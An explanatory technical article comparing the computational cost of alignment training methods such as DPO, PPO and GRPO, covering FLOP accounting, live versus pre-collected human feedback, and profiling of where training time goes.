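# Comparing the computational efficiency of alignment training methods: training time, sampling cost and live versus pre-collected human feedback

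## How alignment methods obtain outputs and human judgments

In alignment training, developers adjust an AI model's behaviour toward what people prefer. For a chatbot, this follows two other stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to answer instructions by imitating example answers. Neither stage provides much information about which of two passable answers a person would prefer. Alignment training adds this information, mostly through comparisons in which someone reads two or more outputs for the same prompt and picks the best.

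The best-known family of methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for another 33,000. The last stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

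Every alignment method needs outputs to learn from and some judgment of them. Human judging and model training normally happen at different times and partly on different material, which causes much of the difficulty in comparing the methods' efficiency. Some methods generate outputs during training. Others start from a file of outputs already paired with judgments, so measuring time from the first training step leaves out the work of producing that file.

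In reinforcement learning terms, the policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing the next token or action. A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete output of the policy, either a text response or a sequence of actions in a game, in a simulator or on a robot. A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt or task, with a label marking the better one.

### One prompt, four procedures

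For example, a labeller compares two responses to the prompt "Explain to a child why the sky is blue". One uses an analogy with bouncing balls, and the other correctly explains the physics of scattering at undergraduate level. The labeller prefers the response with the analogy.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed a way to train on that pair directly. Their method, DPO, works with a quantity s for each response, and it adjusts the policy to make the loss on the second line as small as possible:

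$$s(x,y)=\beta\log\bigl(\pi_\theta(y\,\vert\,x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,\vert\,x)\bigr)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in D}\log\sigma\bigl(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred response (the analogy) and y_l is the rejected one (the physics lecture). D is the dataset of these triples and |D| is its size, so the loss is an average over the dataset. π_θ(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under the policy, which has adjustable parameters θ. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the reference model.

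At the first step, the policy and reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss for the pair is log 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the analogy and halves that of the lecture, the loss falls to about 0.63 with β at 0.1. To compute this loss, the policy only has to assign probabilities to existing text, not generate any.

The loss assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a hidden score r and takes the probability that someone prefers y_w to y_l to be σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to maximize the score while penalizing departures from the reference policy. The optimal policy for this aim has a known form, which they rearrange to express the score as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's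 score is subtracted from the other's, leaving the expression inside σ in the loss. The policy's own probabilities therefore replace a separate scoring model.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) keeps the separate scoring model. In the RLHF version, developers first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Its loss has the same form as DPO's, −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the preference pairs. After this step, the labeller's choice between the two sky explanations affects training only through its small influence on the reward model's parameters. The policy then generates a new explanation, which no person has read, and the reward model scores it. A penalty lowers the score where the policy has drifted from the reference model.

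PPO also trains a value model, which predicts at each token how much reward the rest of the response will earn. The gap between the reward and this prediction is used to compute the advantage A, an estimate of how much better than expected the choice of a token turned out. Updates make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipped objective to keep a single update from changing the policy too much. The method maximizes the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A, where ρ is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, clip keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε, and ε is a small constant. Once ρ exceeds 1+ε for a token with a positive advantage, raising it further does not increase the objective. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues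 (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that PPO requires four models in memory at once (policy, reference, reward and value).

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, gives the reason: the value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token of a response receives a score. In GRPO the policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and the group average serves as the expectation. The advantage of response i is

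$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where r_i is the reward of response i, and mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of all G rewards. Every token of the response receives the same advantage. If the policy writes four explanations of the sky and they score 1, 1, 3 and 3, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Had all four scored 3, none would have stood out and the group would have taught the policy nothing about which explanation is better, though generating it would have cost as much. The training run in *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. The rewards can come from a reward model fitted to human preferences. In mathematics and programming they often come from a checker that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests, and such training needs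 no human preference labels.

In the fourth procedure, people keep judging outputs while the policy trains. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained with PPO and a reward model but kept sending the current policy's outputs to labellers, who chose the best of four. For the sky prompt, a labeller would read four explanations from the partly trained policy, and their choice would be used to train the next version of the reward model. The team retrained the reward model 19 times after its first fit. Three quarters of the labels due after policy training began had to be in by the halfway point, and if labellers fell behind, training paused until they caught up.

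According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and Meta typically gave crowdworkers fresh models to judge about once a week. The algorithm in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updates both the reward model and the policy much more often, after every batch of 64 prompts with one comparison per prompt. Few teams can afford to have people judge every response, and *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) gives this expense as the reason practitioners collect a labelled dataset beforehand.

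### Fresh outputs and fresh judgments

The terms "offline" and "online" cause confusion when applied to alignment methods because they refer both to whether the outputs come from the current policy and to whether people are still judging outputs during training. These can vary independently.

| | Human judgments all collected before policy training | New human judgments arrive during training |
|---|---|---|
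| Outputs from a fixed source | DPO on a stored preference dataset | People label outputs of an unchanging language model while a reward model learns from the labels |
| Outputs from the current policy or a recent version of it | PPO or GRPO with a frozen reward model | PPO with continuing labelling, as in Ziegler and colleagues |

PPO with a frozen reward model, in the lower left cell, generates fresh outputs throughout training, but people gave all the feedback before policy training began. The reward model scores new outputs by generalizing from those earlier judgments, with no check on whether people would agree with the scores. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) classes PPO as online and DPO as offline, but notes that both have to start from the same offline preference dataset.

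Papers use "online" and "offline" so differently that the same procedure can be called either. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) call PPO "online" because the policy produces the responses that the reward model scores. Asghari and colleagues' "offline RLHF" baseline also samples responses from the changing policy and scores them with a reward model, but they call it offline because all its labels concern outputs of the initial model. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) likewise use "offline" for learning in which no further preferences can be requested once training has begun. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang (2026) reserves "online RLHF" for training that continuously collects new preferences. Below, "offline training" and "online training" refer only to the outputs. The terms for the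 judgments are "predetermined feedback" and "live feedback", where live feedback means that people judge the current policy's outputs during training.

The combination in the upper right cell is rare. Asghari and colleagues cite one case, earlier work by Dwaracherla and colleagues, in which new labels improved a reward model while the language model stayed fixed. This was not live feedback in the sense just given, because no policy was learning from the labels.

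Outputs and human judgments can also be more or less fresh. PPO usually takes several optimization passes over a batch of outputs before it generates the next (Ziegler and colleagues took four), so by the last pass the policy differs from the version that generated the batch. Staleness is the number of updates between those two versions. Semi-online training, which later experiments test, refreshes the generating copy of the model only every s updates. Human judgments can also lag behind the current policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's "iterated online RLHF", which presented crowdworkers with several snapshots from different points of training at once to keep the outputs varied. Most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT were of outputs from supervised models, and only some were of outputs from PPO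 policies.

The "human" feedback may also come from a model. Dong and colleagues could not afford live labellers, so they trained a preference model on public datasets and used its judgments instead. Their method obtains feedback during training, but all the human judgments behind it were collected beforehand, so it belongs in the lower left cell. Asghari and colleagues simulate their labellers with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The number of simulated labels may still indicate how many human labels a method would need, but the experiment's running time does not include waiting for people.

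The stored dataset in the upper left cell also had to be sampled and labelled. The DPO procedure of Rafailov and colleagues starts by sampling two responses to every prompt and having people label them, before any training with the DPO loss. They add that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets, in which case whoever built the dataset has already done the sampling and labelling. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that a strong language model now does the judging in most of the popular datasets. For two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the preferred responses came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. Somebody had to run both models over the whole prompt set, but a DPO user who downloads the resulting dataset does not.

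### The meters

Claims about efficiency rely on five main meters.

- Wall-clock time is the time that passes between start and finish, waiting included.
- GPU-hours are the number of graphics processors (GPUs) that a run holds, multiplied by the hours it holds them, busy or idle.
- FLOPs, in this use, are the arithmetic operations that a run performs, regardless of how fast the hardware is.
- Generated tokens measure how much new text the policy has to write; in games, simulators and robotics the counterpart is environment steps, the number of actions the policy takes.
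- Human labels are the judgments that people give, and label efficiency is the performance a method reaches per label, whatever the computing cost.

Training time and FLOP counts are both incomplete measures of efficiency. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) treats training time as the direct measure, and it is proportional to cost when the hardware is rented. FLOPs can be calculated without reference to any hardware, though they have no universal definition. But as *The Framework Tax* (2023) objects, a FLOP count leaves out how far operations can run in parallel. This matters a good deal for alignment training, because a policy generates tokens one after another but can assess a finished response all at once. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warns that researchers who report only the metric that favours their model can misrepresent its efficiency, perhaps unknowingly.

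Which of two methods is more efficient can depend on whether GPU time or labels are counted. In a hypothetical example, two methods reach the same quality. Method A trains on 20,000 stored preference pairs and occupies eight GPUs for 10 hours, or 80 GPU-hours. Method B starts with no labels, collects 2,000 during training, and occupies eight GPUs for 30 hours, or 240 GPU-hours, including time when the GPUs sit idle while people read. Method B therefore uses three times the GPU-hours but a tenth of the labels.

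Whether A or B is faster depends on the accounting boundary, the list of activities included in the comparison. Measured from the start of training, A takes 10 hours of wall-clock time and B takes 30, including B's labelling. A's 20,000 labels must be collected before training starts. If each judgment takes one minute and ten people work in parallel, this takes about 33 hours, so A needs 43 hours in total and B finishes first. If the same labels are used for five training runs, they add less than seven hours to each, and A is faster at about 17 hours per run.

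## Counting the operations each method needs

Calculating a FLOP count requires only the size of a model and the number of tokens it processes, so anyone can compare the compute DPO and GRPO use before running either. The count has a separate term for each activity included in the comparison.

### Cost per token

A language model consists almost entirely of large matrices of parameters. In a forward pass, which computes the output from the input, each of the N parameters is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass takes about 2N FLOPs per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Each layer needs two calculations for this, each as large as the forward one. One is for the layer's own parameters and the other is for the signal passed back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore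 takes about 4N FLOPs per token, and a full training update takes about 6N.

Generating text also takes about 2N FLOPs per token, provided the software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens (in the key-value cache) instead of recomputing them. Generating a response therefore takes about as many FLOPs as processing an existing one of the same length.

These rules are approximations. They omit the attention step, in which the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of width 4,096, attention adds less than 1% for a 500-token response but about 50% for a 30,000-token one. The 6N rule also applies only when training adjusts every parameter. The common technique LoRA freezes the model and trains small added matrices instead. This removes most of the parameter calculations from the backward pass, so an update takes closer to 4N operations.

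For each response in a pair, DPO requires a full update of the policy (6N) and a forward pass through the frozen reference model (2N), for a total of 8N operations per token. The reference model never changes, so a developer who trains on the same pairs several times can compute its probabilities once and reuse them.

GRPO first generates tokens, which takes 2N operations per token. The policy then has to process the same tokens again for the update, at 6N per token, because generation does not keep the intermediate values that the backward pass needs. The minimum is therefore 8N per token. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure because it drops the penalty for drifting from a reference model and takes its rewards from an answer checker, which needs negligible compute. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee,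 Park and colleagues, 2026) counts the same way but also includes prompt tokens in the update.

A reference model adds a forward pass, which brings the total to 10N per token. Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) get the same total in *sGPO* but use 12N, a deliberately high figure that allows for implementation overhead. The ratio ρ in the clipped objective requires each token's probability under the policy that generated it, and some implementations compute this in a separate forward pass, which also brings the total to 12N. A reward model as large as the policy would add the same 2N, so a figure of 12N per token can cover different operations in different papers. PPO also uses a value model, which adds about 8N if it is the same size as the policy, with 2N for its predictions and 6N for its own update. Taking several optimization passes over each batch multiplies only the update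 terms.

The operation count assumed per token can change a comparison between methods. In sGPO, the model first answers every maths problem eight times before training, at 2N per token. The method then discards the problems the model solves in more than three-quarters of attempts, along with most of those it never solves, and trains on the rest with groups of two, four or eight responses. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Sudalairaj and colleagues put the total at 8.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, including 1.6 × 10¹⁸ for the preliminary sampling. Training with eight responses to every problem took 22.3 × 10¹⁸, or 2.5 times as much. Without a reference model, at 8N per token, training would take a third less compute while the preliminary sampling would take the same amount, so by their figures the ratio would fall to 2.3. Sudalairaj and colleagues say instead that sGPO's advantage would grow.

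### A worked example

Suppose a policy has 8 billion parameters and a developer has 60,000 prompts, with responses of 500 tokens each. DPO makes one pass over one pair of responses per prompt, or 60 million tokens. GRPO generates eight responses per prompt, or 240 million tokens, and makes one update on each response. GRPO also uses a reference model and a reward model, each with 8 billion parameters.

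The example ignores prompt tokens. These added only about 3% to the token count in Lee and colleagues' GRPO run with eight responses per prompt, but ignoring them would matter if the prompts were long documents.

The middle column shows DPO when the preference pairs must first be made by generating eight responses per prompt, scoring them with the same reward model and keeping two. All figures are in units of 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

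| Work | DPO on given pairs | DPO on pairs chosen from eight samples | GRPO with eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating responses (2N) | 0 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Scoring with the reward model (2N) | 0 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Reference model (2N) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.84 |
| Updating the policy (6N) | 2.88 | 2.88 | 11.52 |
| Total | 3.84 | 11.52 | 23.04 |

This is illustrative arithmetic, and it does not assume that the three procedures produce equally good models.

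GRPO uses about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, six times as many as DPO on pre-collected pairs (about 3.8 × 10¹⁸). If DPO also has to generate and score its pairs, its total triples to about 1.15 × 10¹⁹, half of GRPO's. Both methods then generate and score 240 million tokens, but GRPO still uses more compute because it trains on all eight responses, while DPO trains on two.

Other assumptions change the ratio almost as much. If an answer checker replaces the reward model, GRPO needs five times as many FLOPs as DPO on given pairs, or four times as many if the developer also removes the reference model. If the developer instead makes three passes over DPO's pairs and stores the reference probabilities, DPO needs 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and the full GRPO run needs only 2.4 times as many.

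The table also leaves out training the reward model, which both GRPO and DPO on sampled pairs need. Training it on 60,000 pairs of the same length would take another 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Adding this to both methods' totals lowers the ratio slightly further, to 1.8. All of these totals exclude human judgments, because reading a response takes a labeller's time but no FLOPs.

### Spreading the cost of a dataset

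A preference dataset can serve many training runs, and each run can then bear part of its cost:

$$C_{\text{run}} = C_{\text{train}} + \frac{C_{\text{data}}}{k}$$

C_train is the compute for one training run, C_data is the compute used once to produce the dataset, and k is the number of runs that use it. In the example, C_data is the 7.68 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for generating and scoring. With two runs, DPO uses 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per run and GRPO uses three times as much. With five runs, GRPO uses 4.3 times as much as DPO, and this ratio approaches six as k grows.

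Leaving out the dataset's cost amounts to assuming that k is infinite. This is legitimate when estimating the cost of the next run for someone who already has the data, such as a developer who has downloaded a public dataset. It is also harmless when calculating the difference in cost between methods that use the same dataset, because C_data cancels. Including the dataset does change the ratio of their costs, which can rise from one half to two thirds, for example.

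The omission is misleading when a method needs outputs from the model it is about to train, because each new model then requires a new dataset, and k stays close to one unless the developer trains the same model repeatedly. Both sides of a comparison should also follow the same counting rule, so an author who counts zero operations for DPO's downloaded pairs should count zero for a downloaded reward model too.

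Generating the data can take far more compute than training on it. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) work with maths problems so hard that 512 attempts by the starting model rarely include a correct one. They sample until an attempt succeeds, then use the opening part of that solution as a starting point for reinforcement learning. A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, so producing one usable solution of D tokens takes about 2ND/p FLOPs. If p were 1 in 5,000, that would be 10,000ND FLOPs, compared with 6ND for one training update on the same solution.

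Setlur and colleagues nevertheless include this sampling in their method's compute total. They report that it reached the same training reward with half the compute of their strongest baseline, which fine-tunes the model on the solutions before reinforcement learning. Their argument for reusing computation from earlier runs would be even stronger for a developer who already had the solutions, but the reported result does not depend on that.

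The method of Lee and colleagues also has a one-off step in which a commercial model writes short hints for each problem, such as the name of a theorem, to make the policy try different approaches. Later runs can reuse the hints, but Lee and colleagues count all 125,000 tokens in the token total for a single run. This is cautious but makes little difference in a run of nine million tokens. Their FLOP total does not include the hints.

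With eight responses per prompt, the method matched the accuracy of GRPO with 32 and used a fifth of the tokens. It reduced FLOPs by a smaller factor, 2.9, because it trains on each response twice, once with the hint in the prompt and once without.

### A published count

Limozin and colleagues show their full calculations for a comparison of three training methods. Their study uses mathematical reasoning with an answer checker rather than human preferences, but it raises the same accounting questions because it mixes stored and fresh outputs. They compared supervised fine-tuning on about 46,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, followed by GRPO, with two methods that use such solutions during reinforcement learning. LUFFY puts one R1 solution into each group alongside seven of the policy's own responses. ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on problems that the policy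 fails to solve. All three started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

LUFFY trained on 64,000 groups (500 steps of 128 prompts each). The seven fresh responses in each group averaged 2,200 tokens and took 8N FLOPs per token. The R1 solution averaged 4,200 tokens and took 6N FLOPs per token, since it did not have to be generated during training. This comes to 1.04 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per group and 6.65 × 10¹⁹ overall. ReLIFT's total is 8.76 × 10¹⁹. For the two-stage recipe, three passes of fine-tuning used 2.43 × 10¹⁹ and the GRPO stage used 1.20 × 10¹⁹, for a reported total of 3.63 × 10¹⁹.

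The two-stage procedure needed the fewest operations and also scored highest, averaging 55.6 on six maths benchmarks. Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and ReLIFT once each and got averages of 46.3 and 48.8. LUFFY's developers had reported 50.1, which is still 5.5 points lower than the two-stage result.

However, the total of 3.63 × 10¹⁹ is for a shortened version of the recipe, with 50 steps of GRPO and a higher learning rate. The standard version ran for 500 steps and scored 57.0. By the same formula, its GRPO stage uses ten times as many FLOPs, and the whole procedure uses about 1.45 × 10²⁰, more than twice LUFFY's total. This is partly because the policy, after fine-tuning on R1's long solutions, produced responses of about 4,200 tokens, nearly twice as long as LUFFY's, so each step took more compute. The shortened recipe therefore uses less compute than LUFFY only because most of the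 gain from GRPO came within the first 50 steps.

None of these totals includes the compute used to generate the R1 solutions. R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so generating 46,000 solutions of 4,200 tokens must have taken at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The true figure is higher because the dataset's developers discarded solutions that were wrong or too long. Adding 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to the shortened recipe's total would raise it by about 40%. LUFFY uses the same solutions, so its total would rise by the same number of FLOPs, and it would then use 1.6 times as much compute as the recipe instead of 1.8 times. Leaving out this compute is defensible here because the solutions come from a public dataset that all the methods share, and including it would not change the order of the methods.

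### Why FLOPs can mispredict time

Generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOPs in Lee and colleagues' GRPO run with eight responses per prompt. It can take a much larger share of the time in online training, because memory traffic often limits the speed of token-by-token generation.

To generate a token, a GPU must move all the model's parameters from its memory to its processing units. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes. A GPU that reads 3 terabytes per second and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would take 5.3 milliseconds to read the parameters and 0.016 milliseconds to perform the 16 billion operations for one token. These speeds are round figures close to those of Nvidia's H100. The processing units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Each token depends on the one before, so the GPU must read the parameters 500 times for a 500-token response,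 which takes about 2.7 seconds.

A reward model of the same size can process the finished response in one forward pass. The hardware then reads the parameters once for all 500 tokens, and the arithmetic takes about 8 milliseconds. Generating the response and processing it with the reward model each require 8 × 10¹² FLOPs, but generation takes over 300 times as long.

Generating many responses at once narrows this gap because they share each reading of the model's weights. On the figures above, about 330 simultaneous responses would keep the processing units busy. In practice, the GPU must also read each response's own key-value cache for every new token. These caches grow with the length of the responses and limit how many responses fit in memory.

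Under good conditions, generation can still use a large share of the GPU's arithmetic capacity. Sudalairaj and colleagues say that their preliminary sampling took about one GPU-hour. At 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, this implies that the H100 ran at more than 40% of its maximum rate. They could sample more than 100,000 responses in one go because the model was not changing. In online training the policy keeps changing, so if each batch must finish before the next update, the GPU has fewer responses to work on at once.

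A method can also cut arithmetic by more than it cuts running time. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses evolution strategies, which have no backward pass. Each update collects responses from 30 slightly altered copies of the model and moves the parameters toward the copies that scored well. This removes the 6N term but still requires all the generation, and responses from different copies cannot share one read of the parameters from memory. Latif and colleagues say they have not established an advantage over GRPO in total running time.

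FLOPs predict time better for diffusion language models than for models that write one token at a time. A diffusion model starts with a fully masked response and fills it in over K steps, processing all D positions at every step, so generating a response takes 2ND × K FLOPs. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses K = 256, which requires 256 times the FLOPs of token-by-token generation. The model processes the whole response each time it reads its parameters from memory, so arithmetic limits the speed.

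These models have no simple exact formula for the probability of a response. Ou and colleagues estimate it from M randomly masked versions of the response, each paired with a version that masks the remaining tokens. They make μ updates on every batch, and the total per response is

$$2ND\,(K + 6\mu M)$$

The 6 arises because a forward and a backward pass together cost three times a forward pass, and every masked version has a partner. With K at 256 and μ at 8, they timed 100 training steps on Nvidia H200 GPUs for three values of M:

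| Masked versions (M) | FLOPs per response | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 608ND | 5.61 |
| 2 | 704ND | 6.78 |
| 4 | 896ND | 9.06 |

Between the first row and the last, FLOPs increase by 47% and time by 61%. A straight line fitted to the three timings implies that each FLOP counted for an update took about 1.4 times as long as one counted for generation. The FLOP count therefore understates the time that updates take for this model, whereas it tends to understate generation time for models that generate one token at a time.

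Ou and colleagues suggest GPU utilization, memory bandwidth and communication between GPUs as possible causes. The formula may also undercount the work, because it has no term for the forward passes that the training objective needs to compare the policy with its earlier version and with a reference model. The number of these passes grows with M.

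## Measuring where training time goes

Operation counts are a poor guide to how long online training takes, because much of that time is spent waiting for memory, for the slowest response or for another model to finish. Profiling includes this waiting because it records how long each part of a run takes. The results also depend on the hardware and software, so two profiles of the same algorithm can look very different.

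### One synchronous step

In synchronous training, each stage waits for the previous one to finish. A step of PPO or GRPO has four stages:

1. **Generate.** The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. Specialised inference software usually does this, using its own copy of the policy.
2. **Score.** A reward model or an answer checker scores the finished responses. In PPO, the reference and value models process them too.
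3. **Update.** Separate training software computes the advantages and adjusts the policy.
4. **Copy weights.** The system sends the new parameters to the inference software, so that the next batch comes from the updated policy.

The generation stage lasts until its longest response is finished. In *APRIL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled responses to maths problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. More than half ended within a few thousand tokens, but a long tail extended almost to the limit.

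The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes about 5.3 milliseconds to read its parameters and generate the next token of every response in a batch, regardless of the batch's size. Suppose one GPU generates 100 responses, of which 99 end by 4,000 tokens and the last runs to 32,000. Ignoring the key-value caches, the 99 finish within 21 seconds and the last finishes after 170. The GPU therefore spends seven-eighths of the generation stage on a single response, using less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity. Any other GPUs that have finished their responses are idle until the update begins.

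In *OPPO*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) profiled PPO on three types of Nvidia GPU and found that GPU utilization was below 40% during generation and higher during scoring and training.

### Generation's share of the runtime

Zhou and colleagues state that generation typically takes more than 90% of total runtime in reinforcement learning for language models. They cite the paper on OpenRLHF, a training framework, for this figure and do not specify a model, response length or set of GPUs.

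Two studies published timings that give lower shares. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for GRPO and DAPO on maths problems. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards prompts whose responses all succeed or all fail. In this study, it generated responses for three times as many prompts as GRPO. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for GRPO on programming problems. Both studies capped responses at 4,096 tokens. The last column is calculated from their timings.

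| Run | Model | GPUs | Responses per step | Generation's share of training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Kim and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | 64 H200s | 8,192 | 43% |
| DAPO, Kim and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | 64 H200s | 24,576 | 62% |
| GRPO, Samanta and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 2 A100s | 256 | 78% |

Kim and colleagues write that generation dominates online training time, but in their GRPO run, generation took 106 seconds of a 248-second step and the update took 104. They point out that 64 copies of the model were generating in parallel, and they expect generation to take a larger share of the step with fewer copies or with models too big for one GPU.

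The gap between the two GRPO runs has several possible causes, which the timings cannot separate. Samanta and colleagues had far fewer GPUs and trained with LoRA, which reduces the computation needed for updates and so raises generation's share of training time. Their responses averaged about 2,300 tokens, and the tasks and models also differed.

A phase's share of runtime also depends on what counts as runtime. In the GRPO run of Samanta and colleagues, training took 3.4 hours and the validation tests at each step took another 4.3 hours. Generation for training took 78% of the training time but only 35% of the total. The share can also change during a run, because response lengths change as the policy learns.

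No single percentage can therefore describe online training in general, and the differences matter to anyone trying to speed it up. If generation takes a share g of a step and new software makes it a times as fast, the whole step becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-g+g/a}$$

The largest gain in generation speed that Zhou and colleagues report is 44%, or a = 1.44. If generation takes 90% of the step's time, this gain would make the step 1.38 times as fast. If generation takes 43%, as Kim and colleagues measured, the step would be only 1.15 times as fast, and even instantaneous generation would not double its speed.

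### Faster software for the same algorithm

APRIL reduces the waiting caused by long responses. It requests 512 responses when the update needs 256, and stops generating once 256 are complete. It stores the unfinished ones and continues them in the next step. This raised tokens generated per second by 24% to 44% with GRPO, depending on the model and dataset, but by only 8% to 11% with DAPO.

OPPO uses a similar method for PPO. It starts a few more prompts than the batch requires and carries the slowest responses over to the next step. It also sends each response to the reward model in chunks of a few hundred tokens, so the reward model can process the beginning while the policy is still generating the rest. The score still depends on the complete response, so the chunking does not change what the policy learns.

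Yan and colleagues compared OPPO with the PPO implementation in TRL, a widely used open-source library, and reported speedups of 1.8 to 2.8 times. On questions from Stack Exchange, a 7-billion-parameter model reached the same reward in 2,300 minutes with OPPO and 4,300 with TRL. For a 3-billion-parameter model on older GPUs, the times were 5,200 and 13,000 minutes. The top of the range is less certain because the paper gives the speedup on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as 2.8 in one place and 2.35 in another. Reward per training step was almost the same with both systems, so nearly all the gain came from shorter steps.

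Most of the reduction in training time came from carrying over slow responses. In a separate breakdown for the 7-billion-parameter model, this alone reduced training time from 4,200 minutes to 2,700, while sending chunks to the reward model reduced it from the same baseline to 3,500.

OPPO's speedup depends heavily on the system it is compared with. On two machines with four GPUs each, a step took 498 seconds with TRL and 111 with OPPO, making OPPO 4.5 times as fast. In a comparison with two more optimized frameworks, a step took 100 seconds with OPPO, 110 with AReaL, and 120 to 125 with two configurations of VeRL, so OPPO was only 1.1 to 1.26 times as fast.

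This makes it hard to attribute a difference in training time to the algorithm, because measured time also depends on the implementation. If a DPO run took 1,000 minutes, the 7-billion-parameter PPO run on Stack Exchange would take 4.3 times as long with TRL and 2.3 times as long with OPPO, although both comparisons are nominally between DPO and PPO.

### Fewer samples and extra waiting

Kim and colleagues tested how well generating fewer responses shortens a training step. Their method, Pilot-Commit, first generates 16 responses to each of 384 prompts. It keeps prompts on which the policy succeeds between 12.5% and 75% of the time, since a group of responses that are all correct or all incorrect gives GRPO no training signal. It then generates another 48 responses for each of 128 retained prompts and trains on all 64 responses per prompt.

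| Method | Responses per step | Generation (seconds) | Update (seconds) | Whole step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8,192 | 106 | 104 | 248 |
| Pilot-Commit | 12,288 | 138 | 115 | 299 |
| DAPO | 24,576 | 280 | 110 | 453 |

DAPO, Pilot-Commit and GRPO train on the same number of responses, so their updates take about the same time. Pilot-Commit generates half as many responses as DAPO, and its step is 34% shorter. GRPO generates a third fewer than Pilot-Commit, but its step is only 17% shorter. When a method generates fewer responses, work that doesn't depend on that number, such as the update, takes up a larger share of the step.

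At some point, generating fewer responses saves almost no time. If a GPU has spare arithmetic capacity and one long response determines when the stage ends, removing short responses does not shorten the stage. For the same reason, OPPO can add a few prompts to each batch with little extra time.

A method can also take longer without generating many more tokens if some responses cannot start until others are finished. SRPO, developed by Samanta and colleagues, generates four ordinary responses to a problem and also takes one that failed. The policy identifies the first wrong step in the failed response and writes four new continuations from just before that step. These continuations cannot start until the failed response is finished and the policy has looked for the error.

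In a run of 11 training steps, SRPO processed 1.08 times as many tokens as GRPO but took 1.51 times as long to train. Samanta and colleagues attribute the extra time to SRPO's second round of generation, which has to follow the first. The search for the error can hardly be the main cause, because a variant that also has a second round but picks the restart point at random took 1.55 times as long as GRPO, with 1.23 times as many tokens. The measurements come from a single run of each method on two GPUs, and more hardware might change the ratio.

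A longer step can still be worthwhile. On the programming problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster. If "faster" here means in fewer training steps, SRPO would need between half and three-quarters of GRPO's training time to reach a given pass rate, even with its longer steps.

Pilot-Commit would have the same problem if it ran its two rounds of generation in sequence. Kim and colleagues avoid this by overlapping each step's pilot round with the previous step's main round, so some responses come from a slightly older policy.

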